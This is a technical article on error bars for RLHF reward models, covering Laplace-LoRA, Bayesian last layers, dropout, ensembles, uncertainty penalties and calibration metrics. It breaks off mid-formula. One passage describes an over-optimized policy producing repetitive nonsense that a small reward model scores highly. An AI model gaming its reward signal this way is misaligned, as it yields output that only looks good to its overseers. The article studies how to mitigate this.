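# How well Bayesian reward models and deep ensembles know when they are wrong: calibration under distribution shift and optimization

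## Reward models and the need for error bars

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on human comparisons between pairs of responses. They then use its estimates in place of human judgments, either to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model further. Training the language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model being trained is called the policy.

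An ordinary reward model scores a response without estimating how reliable that score is. Bayesian reward models and ensembles of reward models are two attempts to add this estimate as an error bar. The error bar matters most for responses unlike the training data, because the reward model has the least evidence about them and optimization tends to produce them.

Some training now uses no learned reward. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the result of the check serves as the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard this as a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because a checker captures a narrow notion of quality and cannot assess helpfulness, tone or style.

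### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so the data consist of triples of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public preference dataset, in which the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

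The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward function. In practice engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a layer that returns a single number. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss over the n pairs in the dataset:

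L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that an annotator prefers the first answer. The annotator did prefer it, so the pair adds −log 0.77, or 0.26, to the loss. Had the annotator chosen the other answer, the pair would have added 1.46, and the gradient on the score difference would have been more than three times as large and in the opposite direction.

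Pairwise data determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant that depends on the prompt to every score leaves the fit unchanged. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3, for example, produce the same probability and loss as scores of 1.5 and 0.3. This is harmless for a single model but not for an error bar computed from several. Two reward models might agree on every comparison in the dataset and still score a given response a hundred points apart, which would make their spread meaningless. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses a similar term for its ensembles and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

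### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may predict a preference of 50% because the two responses are about equally good and annotators would split between them, or because its training data contained nothing like them. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from randomness in the labels. More data would not remove it, but would remove the second kind, called epistemic.

The variance of a label splits into the two parts exactly. Write Y for the label (1 if the annotator prefers y, 0 if not), X for the prompt and pair, and θ for the weights of the reward model, about which the data leave some doubt:

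Var[Y | X] = Var over θ of E[Y | X, θ] + mean over θ of Var[Y | X, θ]

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If every set of weights that fits the data gives a preference probability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half of those sets give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, the average probability and total variance are the same, but 0.16 of the variance is epistemic. A reward model that returns one score per response cannot distinguish these cases.

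*RewardUQ* concludes that any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Under the standard model, r(x, y) is a fixed but unknown number, and all the label noise comes from the annotator's choice, which is modeled as a biased coin flip (a Bernoulli draw) with probability σ(r − r′).

Some researchers assume instead that the reward is noisy too, drawn from a Gaussian with mean r(x, y) and a standard deviation s(x, y) that the network also predicts. The noise flattens the preference curve. With a standard deviation of 2 on each response, the score difference of 1.2 from the example gives a preference probability of about 0.64 instead of 0.77. The predicted standard deviation acts as an error bar, but it measures only aleatoric uncertainty. It can be narrow on a prompt that the training data never covered, even if it is wide on one that divides annotators, which is the opposite of what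 is needed to catch the reward model's mistakes.

Neither account quite fits real annotators. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Liu and colleagues stress that people differ in values and expertise, not only by chance. If two groups reliably disagree about which of two responses is better, a single reward function fitted to both groups will give the responses similar scores, making the stable disagreement look like random choice. More data from the same groups would not correct this, so a well-estimated epistemic error bar can be narrow around a score that reflects neither group's preferences.

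### Two ways to leave the training data

Users can cause distribution shift. A reward model trained on chat, for example, may have to score legal advice or a proof. An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), varied the prompts and the responses separately. Even without any shift, the reward model judged only 72.3% of comparisons correctly, and its predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

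The other shift comes from optimization, and it arises even when the prompts stay the same. RLHF adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one at the start of training, and λ sets the price of moving. As the policy changes, so do the responses that the reward model has to score. Liu and colleagues put it in terms of two distributions: the reward model learned under one, P₀, and the optimized policy generates another, so good accuracy under P₀ guarantees little. The penalty restrains the movement, but it takes no account of whether the reward model is right or wrong about any particular response. Nor does the score. As *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out, a policy without a signal of uncertainty treats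 all reward estimates as equally trustworthy.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models trained on the same data can differ. They trained 25 models for each task and size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On held-out summary comparisons, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so this standard test barely distinguished them. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time, and their rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further during reinforcement learning.

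A policy trained for too long against a reward model can end up producing nonsense. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes one such policy, trained against a small reward model. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, it repeated a string of phrases about ensuring "compliance" and "quality". The small model scored the answer 7.1, while the larger reward model that stood in for true preference in the simulation scored it −0.9.

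### Why the highest score is too high

Part of the trouble comes from selection alone, even when none of the responses are strange. Suppose 100 responses all have a true quality of zero, and the reward model adds to each an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest score averages 2.5, all of it error. The highest score averages 1.5 among 10 responses and 3.2 among 1,000. It grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is slow but has no upper limit.

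If the responses also differ in true quality, again with standard deviation 1, the best score among 100 averages about 3.5, half of it real quality and half error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule for choosing among K noisy candidates. With fresh measurements, the winner's measured value overstates its true value by (1 − h²) · σ · κ on average, where σ is the spread of the measured values, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the measured variance that reflects true differences. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006).

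The selected response can be a good choice even when its score is inflated. In the last example, it really is 1.8 better than average. Selection goes wrong when some scores are noisier than others, because the noisier scores then come out highest disproportionately often. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) studies options observed with different amounts of noise and finds that choosing the one with the highest observed value can be arbitrarily bad.

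Suppose 90 of the 100 responses are ordinary. Their true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are odd, with a true quality of −1 and an error standard deviation of 3. The highest-scoring response is then an odd one about two times in three. The highest score averages about 4.0, but the true quality of the response that gets it averages 0.1, little better than a random pick. The highest-scoring ordinary response has an average true quality of 2.2.

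Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that using a reward model to pick from more answers can lower accuracy. They had a small language model answer each school mathematics problem many times and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 samples per problem.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

An obvious remedy is to rank responses by r − k·u instead of r, where u is the error bar and k sets how much it counts. Most proposals for u are based on one of three objects. The MAP model is the most probable set of weights given the data, which in practice is the reward model that ordinary training produces. The posterior is the full probability distribution over weights given the data, and u is then the spread of the scores those weights produce. An ensemble is a handful of reward models with different random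 seeds, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.

Uncertainty in the scores also makes the preference between two answers uncertain. If the two answers about South Africa score 1.5 ± 0.5 and 0.3 ± 0.5, the difference lies between 0.2 and 2.2, and the preference probability lies between 55% and 90%. With error bars of ± 0.7, the intervals would overlap, and it would no longer be safe to say which answer is better.

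Whether the subtraction helps depends on where u is large. The table shows the subtraction with k = 1 for the 90 ordinary and ten odd responses.

| Error bar u | An odd response wins | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67% | 0.1 |
| Matches the actual error: 0.5 on ordinary responses, 3 on odd ones | 18% | 1.7 |
| The same on every response | 67% | 0.1 |
| Misplaced: 1 on ordinary responses, 0.5 on odd ones | 77% | −0.2 |

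An error bar of constant width lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking, however large k is. One that is wide in the wrong places makes the ranking worse. The overall scale of u hardly matters if someone can tune k, since doubling u and halving k leaves the penalty unchanged. An error bar can therefore be far too narrow everywhere and still support a good penalty, provided it is widest where the reward model's errors are largest.

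Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real responses. They trained a second network on typical responses and used its prediction error as u. When this network learned to predict the reward model's internal features, accuracy at 512 samples rose from 71.2% with the raw score to 81.0%. When it learned to predict a random network's features, with the same penalty formula and weight, accuracy reached only 74.9%.

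The subtraction has some theoretical support, though less than its popularity might suggest. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of the reward with a worse one, subject to a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. If the belief is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the worst case is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence. They set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, which leaves no k to tune. When they instead average over the uncertain reward in the usual Bayesian way, without the adversary, they get μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty. The minus sign therefore comes from wanting protection against reward errors, not from Bayesian inference alone. Hahami and colleagues add that the variance term is useful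 only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

A model that is well calibrated on past data can still be wrong about the option it rates best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomized historical data, yet its top-rated option delivers no benefit because that option lies where data were sparse.

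For an ensemble or a posterior, u measures how much the reward functions that fit the data disagree with one another, whereas the error is the distance between the chosen function and what people actually prefer. The two rise together only if some of the fitted functions come near the truth on the response in question. If all of them extrapolate in the same wrong direction, the error bar stays narrow around a bad score. Each method therefore has to be tested to see whether its error bar grows where the reward model is wrong.

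## How each method computes its uncertainty

An error bar measures the spread of the scores that a response could plausibly have, given the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) sorts the methods for computing it by two properties. The first is the source of the plausible scores, which can be separately trained models, random draws around a single trained model, or a formula. The second is how much of the network varies, which can be all of it or only the last layer. Training models separately and varying more of the network generally require more computation.

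### Laplace-LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model by training relatively few weights. It freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so a layer with input a computes W₀a + BAa. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 65,536. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which treats only the adapter weights as uncertain.

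The procedure starts with ordinary training, which finds the maximum a posteriori (MAP) adapter weights. These weights maximize the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus the log of the prior, which is a Gaussian over the adapter weights θ with mean zero and variance 1/λ. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian LoRA methods, starts from a standard fine-tuning checkpoint and labels it a maximum-likelihood estimate.

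The next step is to measure the curvature at that point. The slope of the log posterior is zero at its maximum, so nearby it looks like an upside-down bowl. The curvature of the bowl is how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move. The Laplace approximation replaces the true posterior with the Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature:

θ | data ≈ N(θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F is the Fisher information, a version of the curvature that cannot produce negative variances. For pairwise comparisons it is

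F = Σ over pairs of p(1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)(g⁺ − g⁻)ᵀ

where p is the predicted preference probability, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the adapter weights. Inverting the matrix turns high curvature into low variance. With λ = 1, a direction with curvature 99 gets a variance of 0.01. A direction that no comparison tested has a curvature of zero and keeps its prior variance of 1.

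To get from weights to rewards, the method linearizes the network around the MAP weights:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_MAP(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ_MAP)

A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the reward has mean r_MAP and variance

u² = gᵀ Σ g

The linearized version leaves the score unchanged and adds an error bar. One can instead draw weights from the Gaussian and run the full network with each draw, but Yang and colleagues note that the linearized version often predicts better.

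The prior precision λ largely sets the width of the error bar in directions that the comparisons did not constrain. Yang and colleagues choose λ by maximizing the model evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Gaussian gives a closed-form estimate of the evidence, so they need no held-out data. The error bar on an unfamiliar response therefore depends heavily on a value fitted to the training data.

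F is too large to use directly. Rank-8 adapters on LLaMA2-7B, the model in the 2023 experiments, had about 6 million weights. F has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about 36 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) shrinks F first by ignoring correlations between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Each training example contributes (aaᵀ) ⊗ (bbᵀ) to a layer's block, where a is the layer's input, b is the gradient at its output, and the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. To shrink the block, KFAC sums aaᵀ and bbᵀ separately over the examples and stores only the two sums.

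For a layer connecting D units to G units, Kronecker factorization cuts memory from the order of D²G² to D² + G² (*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, 2022). An adapter matrix of 4,096 by 8 then needs 17 million numbers instead of a billion. The frozen weight matrix holds just as many, so Yang and colleagues also compress the larger factor to a low rank.

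Summing the factors separately treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as unrelated across examples. *Laplace Redux* (2021), an overview of Laplace methods with a software library, warns that the resulting approximation can still be crude. Keeping only the diagonal of F takes less computation, but it cannot represent how weights within a layer vary together. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) gives this as its reason for preferring KFAC. In the LLaMA2 experiments, the diagonal version did not consistently improve calibration.

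Yang and colleagues applied the method to reward models in 2024. They also combined it with ensembles by fitting a Gaussian to each of n reward models and computing the variance of the average score as (1/n²) Σ uᵢ², where uᵢ is the error bar (one standard deviation) on model i's score. This formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, and it leaves out how much their scores disagree. If five models each have an error bar of 1, the average has an error bar of 0.45, whether the five scores are identical or range from −3 to 3.

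### A Bayesian last layer

The calculation is much simpler if only the final linear layer is uncertain. The reward is then r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding, the list of numbers that the rest of the network computes for a prompt and response. The gradient of r with respect to θ is z itself, so the linearization is exact. The formulas become

H = Σ over pairs of w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, with w = p(1 − p)

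u² = zᵀ H⁻¹ z

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits this posterior to a finished reward model without changing its training or architecture.

The weight w is 0.25 when the model gives each side of a comparison a 50% chance, 0.09 when it gives one side 90%, and about 0.01 when it gives one side 99%. A 50% comparison therefore counts about 25 times as much as a 99% comparison, because a nearly certain outcome provides little information about the exact size of the score difference.

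Suppose the embedding has two features. One describes the response, such as its level of detail. The other describes the prompt, such as how technical the question is, so both responses in a pair always share its value. The training data contain 100 pairs that differ by 1 in the response feature, and annotators split about evenly on them, which makes every w equal to 0.25. With λ = 1,

H = diag(100 × 0.25 + 1, 0 + 1) = diag(26, 1)

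Two new responses to the same prompt have features (1, 3) and (2, 3). The variances of their scores are 1/26 + 9 = 9.04 and 4/26 + 9 = 9.15, so each score has a standard deviation of about 3. Their features differ by (1, 0), so the difference between their scores has a variance of 1/26 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. The model can estimate this difference about 15 times more precisely than either score because nearly all the uncertainty in the two scores is a shared error that cancels.

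Some researchers leave out the weights w. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) request new comparisons in batches and refit θ after each batch. Refitting changes every w, so a weighted H would have to be recomputed each time, whereas an unweighted H only needs the new pairs added. *RewardUQ* also drops the weights to save computation, although for a fixed dataset they could be computed in one pass after training.

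Omitting the weights shrinks the error bars and removes the distinction between informative and uninformative comparisons. No w exceeds 0.25, so without the weights each pair counts at least four times as much, and error bars in well-covered directions shrink by about half or more. In the example, the 26 becomes 101 and the standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Tuning the penalty strength k can make up for a uniform shrinkage, but it cannot restore the lost distinction. Suppose two features each varied in 100 pairs, but the pairs were toss-ups for the first feature and predicted with 99% confidence for the second. The standard deviations are 0.20 for the first and 0.71 for the second with the weights, but 0.10 for both without them.

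Das and colleagues show that the weighted error bar is at most √κ times the unweighted one, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/w. If the model predicts some comparisons with 99% probability, √κ is at least 10. A factor that large is tolerable in a theorem about how fast learning proceeds, but not for someone who wants to take the error bar's width literally.

Their analysis also justifies the weighted error bar without assuming the prior is correct. With high probability, the error in a score difference is at most a fixed multiple of that difference's error bar. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the embedding. If people care about something that the frozen embedding doesn't represent, no choice of θ can express it, and the error bar doesn't reflect the resulting mistakes.

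The 2023 LLaMA2 experiments compared the last-layer restriction with the full method on multiple-choice questions, not rewards. On a small common-sense dataset, the fine-tuned model's confidence was off by 31.2 percentage points on average. Treating only the output layer's adapter as uncertain reduced this error to 22.8 points, and treating all adapters as uncertain reduced it to 2.1. When Yang and colleagues set aside part of the training data to tune λ, the gap narrowed, with errors of 11.6 points for the last-layer version and 7.8 for the full method. In that setting, temperature scaling, which divides all the model's outputs by one fitted number, had an error of 12.8 points. A single overall correction could therefore achieve much of the improvement on this dataset, but it would not help distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones.

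### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. This method scores the same response K times with the same trained weights but a different random subset (called a mask) each time, then uses the mean as the score and the standard deviation as the error bar.

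If dropout sits just before a linear reward head, the error bar has an exact formula. With each unit switched off with probability q and the remaining ones scaled up by 1/(1 − q),

u² = q/(1 − q) · Σ θᵢ² zᵢ²

The number of comparisons does not appear in the dropout formula, so more data changes dropout's error bar only by changing the weights. In the Laplace formula, more data adds directly to H. The two methods can even produce opposite results for a feature that never differed within a training pair. Regularization pulls that feature's weight to zero, so dropout assigns it no uncertainty, while last-layer Laplace assigns it the full prior variance. If two later responses differ in that feature, only the Laplace error bar widens.

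Monte Carlo dropout also works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the comparisons themselves, and the result implies a reward:

r(x, y) = τ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. If training made a response 20 times more likely and τ = 0.1, its reward is 0.30 plus the last term. Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between them.

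*RewardUQ* places the dropout layer right before the output layer of such a policy, draws 20 masks, and computes the implied reward under each. It tries dropout rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) uses the spread to decide which comparisons to request, and sets the rate at 5%. In its initial tests, dropout performed about as well as an epistemic network, a small add-on network trained to express uncertainty, and needed less memory. In another check, the log probabilities of wrong answers varied strongly across masks. This is encouraging, but the check measured the probability of factual answers, not the accuracy of implied rewards.

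### Ensembles

For an ensemble of K reward models, the score and error bar are the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores:

r = (1/K) Σ rₖ and u² = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (rₖ − r)²

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty around one solution, but the separately trained networks in an ensemble can reach different solutions. How much these solutions differ depends on how much the networks share.

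The members of a pretrain ensemble have the least in common, because each starts from a language model pretrained with a different seed. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the seed determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, while all five members shared the architecture, text corpus and preference data. The members of a finetune ensemble all start from one pretrained model, so they differ only through the randomness of fine-tuning.

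The members of a LoRA ensemble share the same frozen pretrained weights. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head. The adapters change the computation throughout the network, so the members can develop different embeddings. The members may still end up alike, so some researchers penalize similarity between them during training.

Small heads on a frozen backbone also share the embedding. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a two-layer network with 128 units per layer. The heads differ in their random starting weights, and a term in the loss substitutes for a prior by discouraging each head from moving far from its own. Training brings the heads to similar values for weights that the comparisons constrain, while the other weights stay near their starting values in each head.

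In the two-feature example, suppose linear heads start with random weights of standard deviation 1, and training pulls them back towards those starting points as strongly as the prior would. Their weights on the untested prompt feature keep a standard deviation of 1, as in the Laplace posterior. Their weights on the response feature have a standard deviation of only about 0.04, compared with 0.20 in the posterior. All heads saw the same labels, so their disagreement does not reflect the chance that other annotators would have answered differently. Some ensembles add this missing part by training each member on a resampled version of the dataset.

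### Training and scoring costs

The table uses the settings of *RewardUQ* for dropout, small heads and LoRA adapters, and those of Eisenstein and colleagues for the larger ensembles.

| Method | What varies | What is shared | Extra training | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | Adapter weights, under a fitted Gaussian | Frozen backbone, one trained adapter | One pass over the data for the curvature | One forward and one backward pass |
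| Last-layer Laplace | Weights of the linear head | Embedding | One pass over the data to build H | One forward pass and a small matrix product |
| Dropout on a DPO policy, 20 masks | Units switched off | All weights | None beyond DPO with dropout on | One pass each through policy and reference model, with the policy's output layer run 20 times |
| 20 small heads | Starting point of each head | Embedding | 20 small networks | One forward pass and 20 small heads |
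| 8 LoRA adapters | Starting point of each adapter and head | Frozen backbone | 8 adapter fine-tuning runs in place of one | 8 forward passes |
| Finetune ensemble of 5 | Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained starting point | 5 full fine-tuning runs in place of one | 5 forward passes |
| Pretrain ensemble of 5 | Pretraining seed | Architecture, corpus, preference data | 5 pretraining and 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 forward passes |

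Yang and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA added 1% to 5% to memory use and 2% to 14% to running time when training LLaMA2-7B. They computed the curvature ten times in those runs, and estimate that computing it once would add about 1%. Computing error bars after training adds more overhead, because each one requires the gradient of the reward with respect to all the adapter weights, and therefore a backward pass that an ordinary score does not require.

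For last-layer Laplace, H is a matrix of 16.8 million entries when the embedding has 4,096 numbers. Inverting it once is easy, and multiplying by the inverse takes little time compared with a forward pass through billions of weights. Twenty small heads on the same embedding have roughly 10 million weights in total. *RewardUQ* could therefore test both methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but stopped at 4 billion for LoRA ensembles and dropout because of their computational demands.

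The compute needed for scoring matters most in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores every response that the policy generates. A pretrain ensemble of five also requires pretraining five large language models that differ only in their seeds, and few groups can pretrain even one.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

The error bar on a single score includes uncertainty about the constant C(x) for each prompt, which no number of comparisons between responses to that prompt can reduce. This uncertainty makes up almost the whole error bar in the two-feature example. With 100,000 comparisons instead of 100, the standard deviation of the difference would fall from 0.2 to 0.006, while that of each score would remain at 3. The value of C(x) does not matter, because adding it to every score changes neither the best of n responses nor the policy that maximizes reward minus the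 KL penalty.

The calculation that gave 55% to 90% for the two answers about South Africa treats their error bars as separate uncertainties, which can make the interval absurdly wide. *RewardUQ* combines error bars the same way, with a range of half a standard deviation in each direction for its Bayesian linear head. For the two responses in the example, which the model scores about equally, this would put the preference probability anywhere between 5% and 95%. Using half a standard deviation of the difference between their scores instead gives 48% to 52%.

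The offset also weakens the penalty on uncertain responses. A third response to the same prompt, with features (10, 3), is far more detailed than anything in the training data. Its standard deviation is 3.6, compared with 3.0 for the response at (1, 3). Subtracting one standard deviation from each score therefore lowers the third response's score by only 0.6 more, although the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is 1.8. On a prompt with a technicality of 30 instead of 3, the extra penalty would shrink to 0.06.

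Each ensemble member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Averaging the scores is harmless because the constants average to another constant. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum and median become meaningless. If one member's scores for a prompt lie 100 points below the others', the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble behaves like a single model. The standard deviation is then large for every response, and the small differences between responses depend on whether the members' constants happen to correlate with the rest of their scores for each response. With five members, such chance correlations are often strong. When they are negative, a penalty on the standard deviation favours the responses that the members disagree about most.

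One remedy is to compute the uncertainty of a difference directly. For last-layer Laplace this is

u² = (z₁ − z₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z₁ − z₂)

and for Laplace-LoRA the same expression holds with gradients in place of embeddings and Σ in place of H⁻¹. For ensembles and dropout, the equivalent is to subtract one score from the other within each member or mask, then take the standard deviation of the results. Das and colleagues use the difference in embeddings when deciding which pairs to send to annotators. Liu and colleagues note that statisticians may want uncertainty for a parameter, a win probability, a ranking or a policy's value. The recent guarantees they review for settings with several responses per prompt concern reward differences.

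Cancelling the constant does not remove uncertainty that matters. Das and colleagues construct a case in which the feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except a rare one, where it is (−0.5, 0.87). A reward model trained only on the common prompts ranks the two responses to the rare prompt in the wrong order. With H = diag(26, 1), the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 on the common prompts and 0.9 on the rare one, so the error bar is wider on the prompt the model gets wrong.

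Computing the difference requires a second response. Active learning always provides one, but best-of-n sampling with a penalty computes an error bar for each response separately. A common reference can replace the second response, such as the average embedding of the n candidates or a response from the model before optimization.

The other remedy is the extra loss term γ(r⁺ + r⁻)², which fixes the constant on the training prompts by pulling the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. If the two responses in each of the example's 100 training pairs had features (1, 3) and (2, 3), and H included the curvature of this term with γ = 0.01, the standard deviation of each score would fall from 3 to 0.37, while that of the difference would stay at about 0.2. The constant is less firmly fixed on unfamiliar prompts. At a technicality of 10, the two scores would have standard deviations of 1.4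 and 1.3, though most of this uncertainty would again cancel in the difference.

*RewardUQ* does not apply the term to its Bayesian linear head, so that head's error bars still contain the offset. For the small heads, its hyperparameter search resulted in γ = 0 for three of the ten base models, all with the pull towards the starting weights switched on. That pull also keeps the constants from drifting, but each head retains its initial random offset. Dropout on a DPO policy has no free constant if the Z(x) term is left out, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one under every dropout mask. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have this problem, because those labels fix the level of the scores as well as the differences between them.

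## Judging uncertainty when the true posterior is unknown

Nobody can compare a reward model's error bars with the correct ones. The correct error bar for a response is the spread of its score under the exact posterior, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe as intractable for all but the simplest networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes a great deal of compute, has supplied reference posteriors for some networks, and approximations that take less compute often differ substantially from them. The actual error of a score can't be measured either, because annotators report which response they prefer, not the reward itself.

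Even the exact posterior would be correct only relative to a chosen model. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modeling convention, since it depends on the model class and its inputs. For example, stable disagreement between two groups of annotators looks like label noise until the reward model receives the annotator's group as an input and can learn the difference from data.

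Researchers therefore judge error bars by proxies, which measure something related to an error bar's quality. A bad error bar can still score well on any of them.

### Why a better loss function does not help

Probabilities are easier to judge than the error bars on them, because the log loss is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. An error bar requires a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that no loss function seems to give a learner the same incentive to report this distribution faithfully.

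Suppose the evidence supports two values of a preference probability equally, 0.5 and 0.9. If the loss uses their average, 0.7, the expected loss is 0.61, the same as for a prediction of exactly 0.7 with no uncertainty. If the loss is instead the average of the losses at 0.5 and 0.9, reporting both values, as the evidence warrants, gives an expected loss of 0.73, while predicting exactly 0.7 still gives 0.61. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) finds more generally that minimizing such losses pushes a learner to claim more or less confidence than the data warrant.

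This problem also makes it hard to choose how much disagreement to train into a reward model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z and computes a different reward function for each value of z, so it works like an ensemble inside one network. The training loss averages the ordinary comparison loss over z, which by itself pulls all the functions towards the same fit. A second term, with weight λ, preserves some disagreement by pulling the weights towards their starting values, the same method that keeps small heads apart. Lowering λ can only improve the fit to the training comparisons, so developers cannot use that fit to choose the right amount of disagreement. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses the same kind of network in a reward model of about nine billion parameters, with 100 values of z for uncertainty and one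 for the point estimate.

### Held-out likelihood and calibration error

The most common tests use comparisons that the reward model did not train on. Held-out log-likelihood is the average log probability that the model gave to the annotators' choices. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the predictions into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of comparisons in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

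Here is an example with 1,000 comparisons, in which the prediction is the probability of the response that the model favours.

| Average prediction | Comparisons | Model was right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 52% | 3 points | 1.2 points |
| 75% | 400 | 70% | 5 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% | 200 | 83% | 12 points | 2.4 points |

The ECE is 5.6 points. The average log loss is about 0.635, compared with 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. Correcting the three predictions to 52%, 70% and 83% would lower the log loss to 0.612. The remaining loss could come from annotator disagreement or from patterns the model hasn't learned, and we can't tell which from the log loss alone.

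Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so a naive ECE calculation would find that the first response is preferred 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* therefore includes each comparison twice, once in each order, with the label flipped to match. A model that predicts 50% for every comparison then has an ECE of exactly zero, because half of the labels are always 1. Its log-likelihood is no better than chance, which is a good reason to report both metrics.

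Both measures use only the predicted probability, so shuffling the error bars among the test responses wouldn't change either result. Epistemic uncertainty still affects both measures if the model averages its preference probabilities over the posterior, because the average moves towards 50% where the posterior is wide. But temperature scaling can have the same effect without identifying unfamiliar responses. Better calibration after adding a Laplace approximation or an ensemble is therefore only weak evidence that the error bars are accurate.

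### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* extends ECE to intervals. Its error bars give each comparison an upper and a lower bound on the preference probability, and its expected bound calibration error (EBCE) checks whether the observed frequencies respect those bounds:

EBCE = Σ over bins of (share in the bin) × max(observed frequency − average upper bound, 0)

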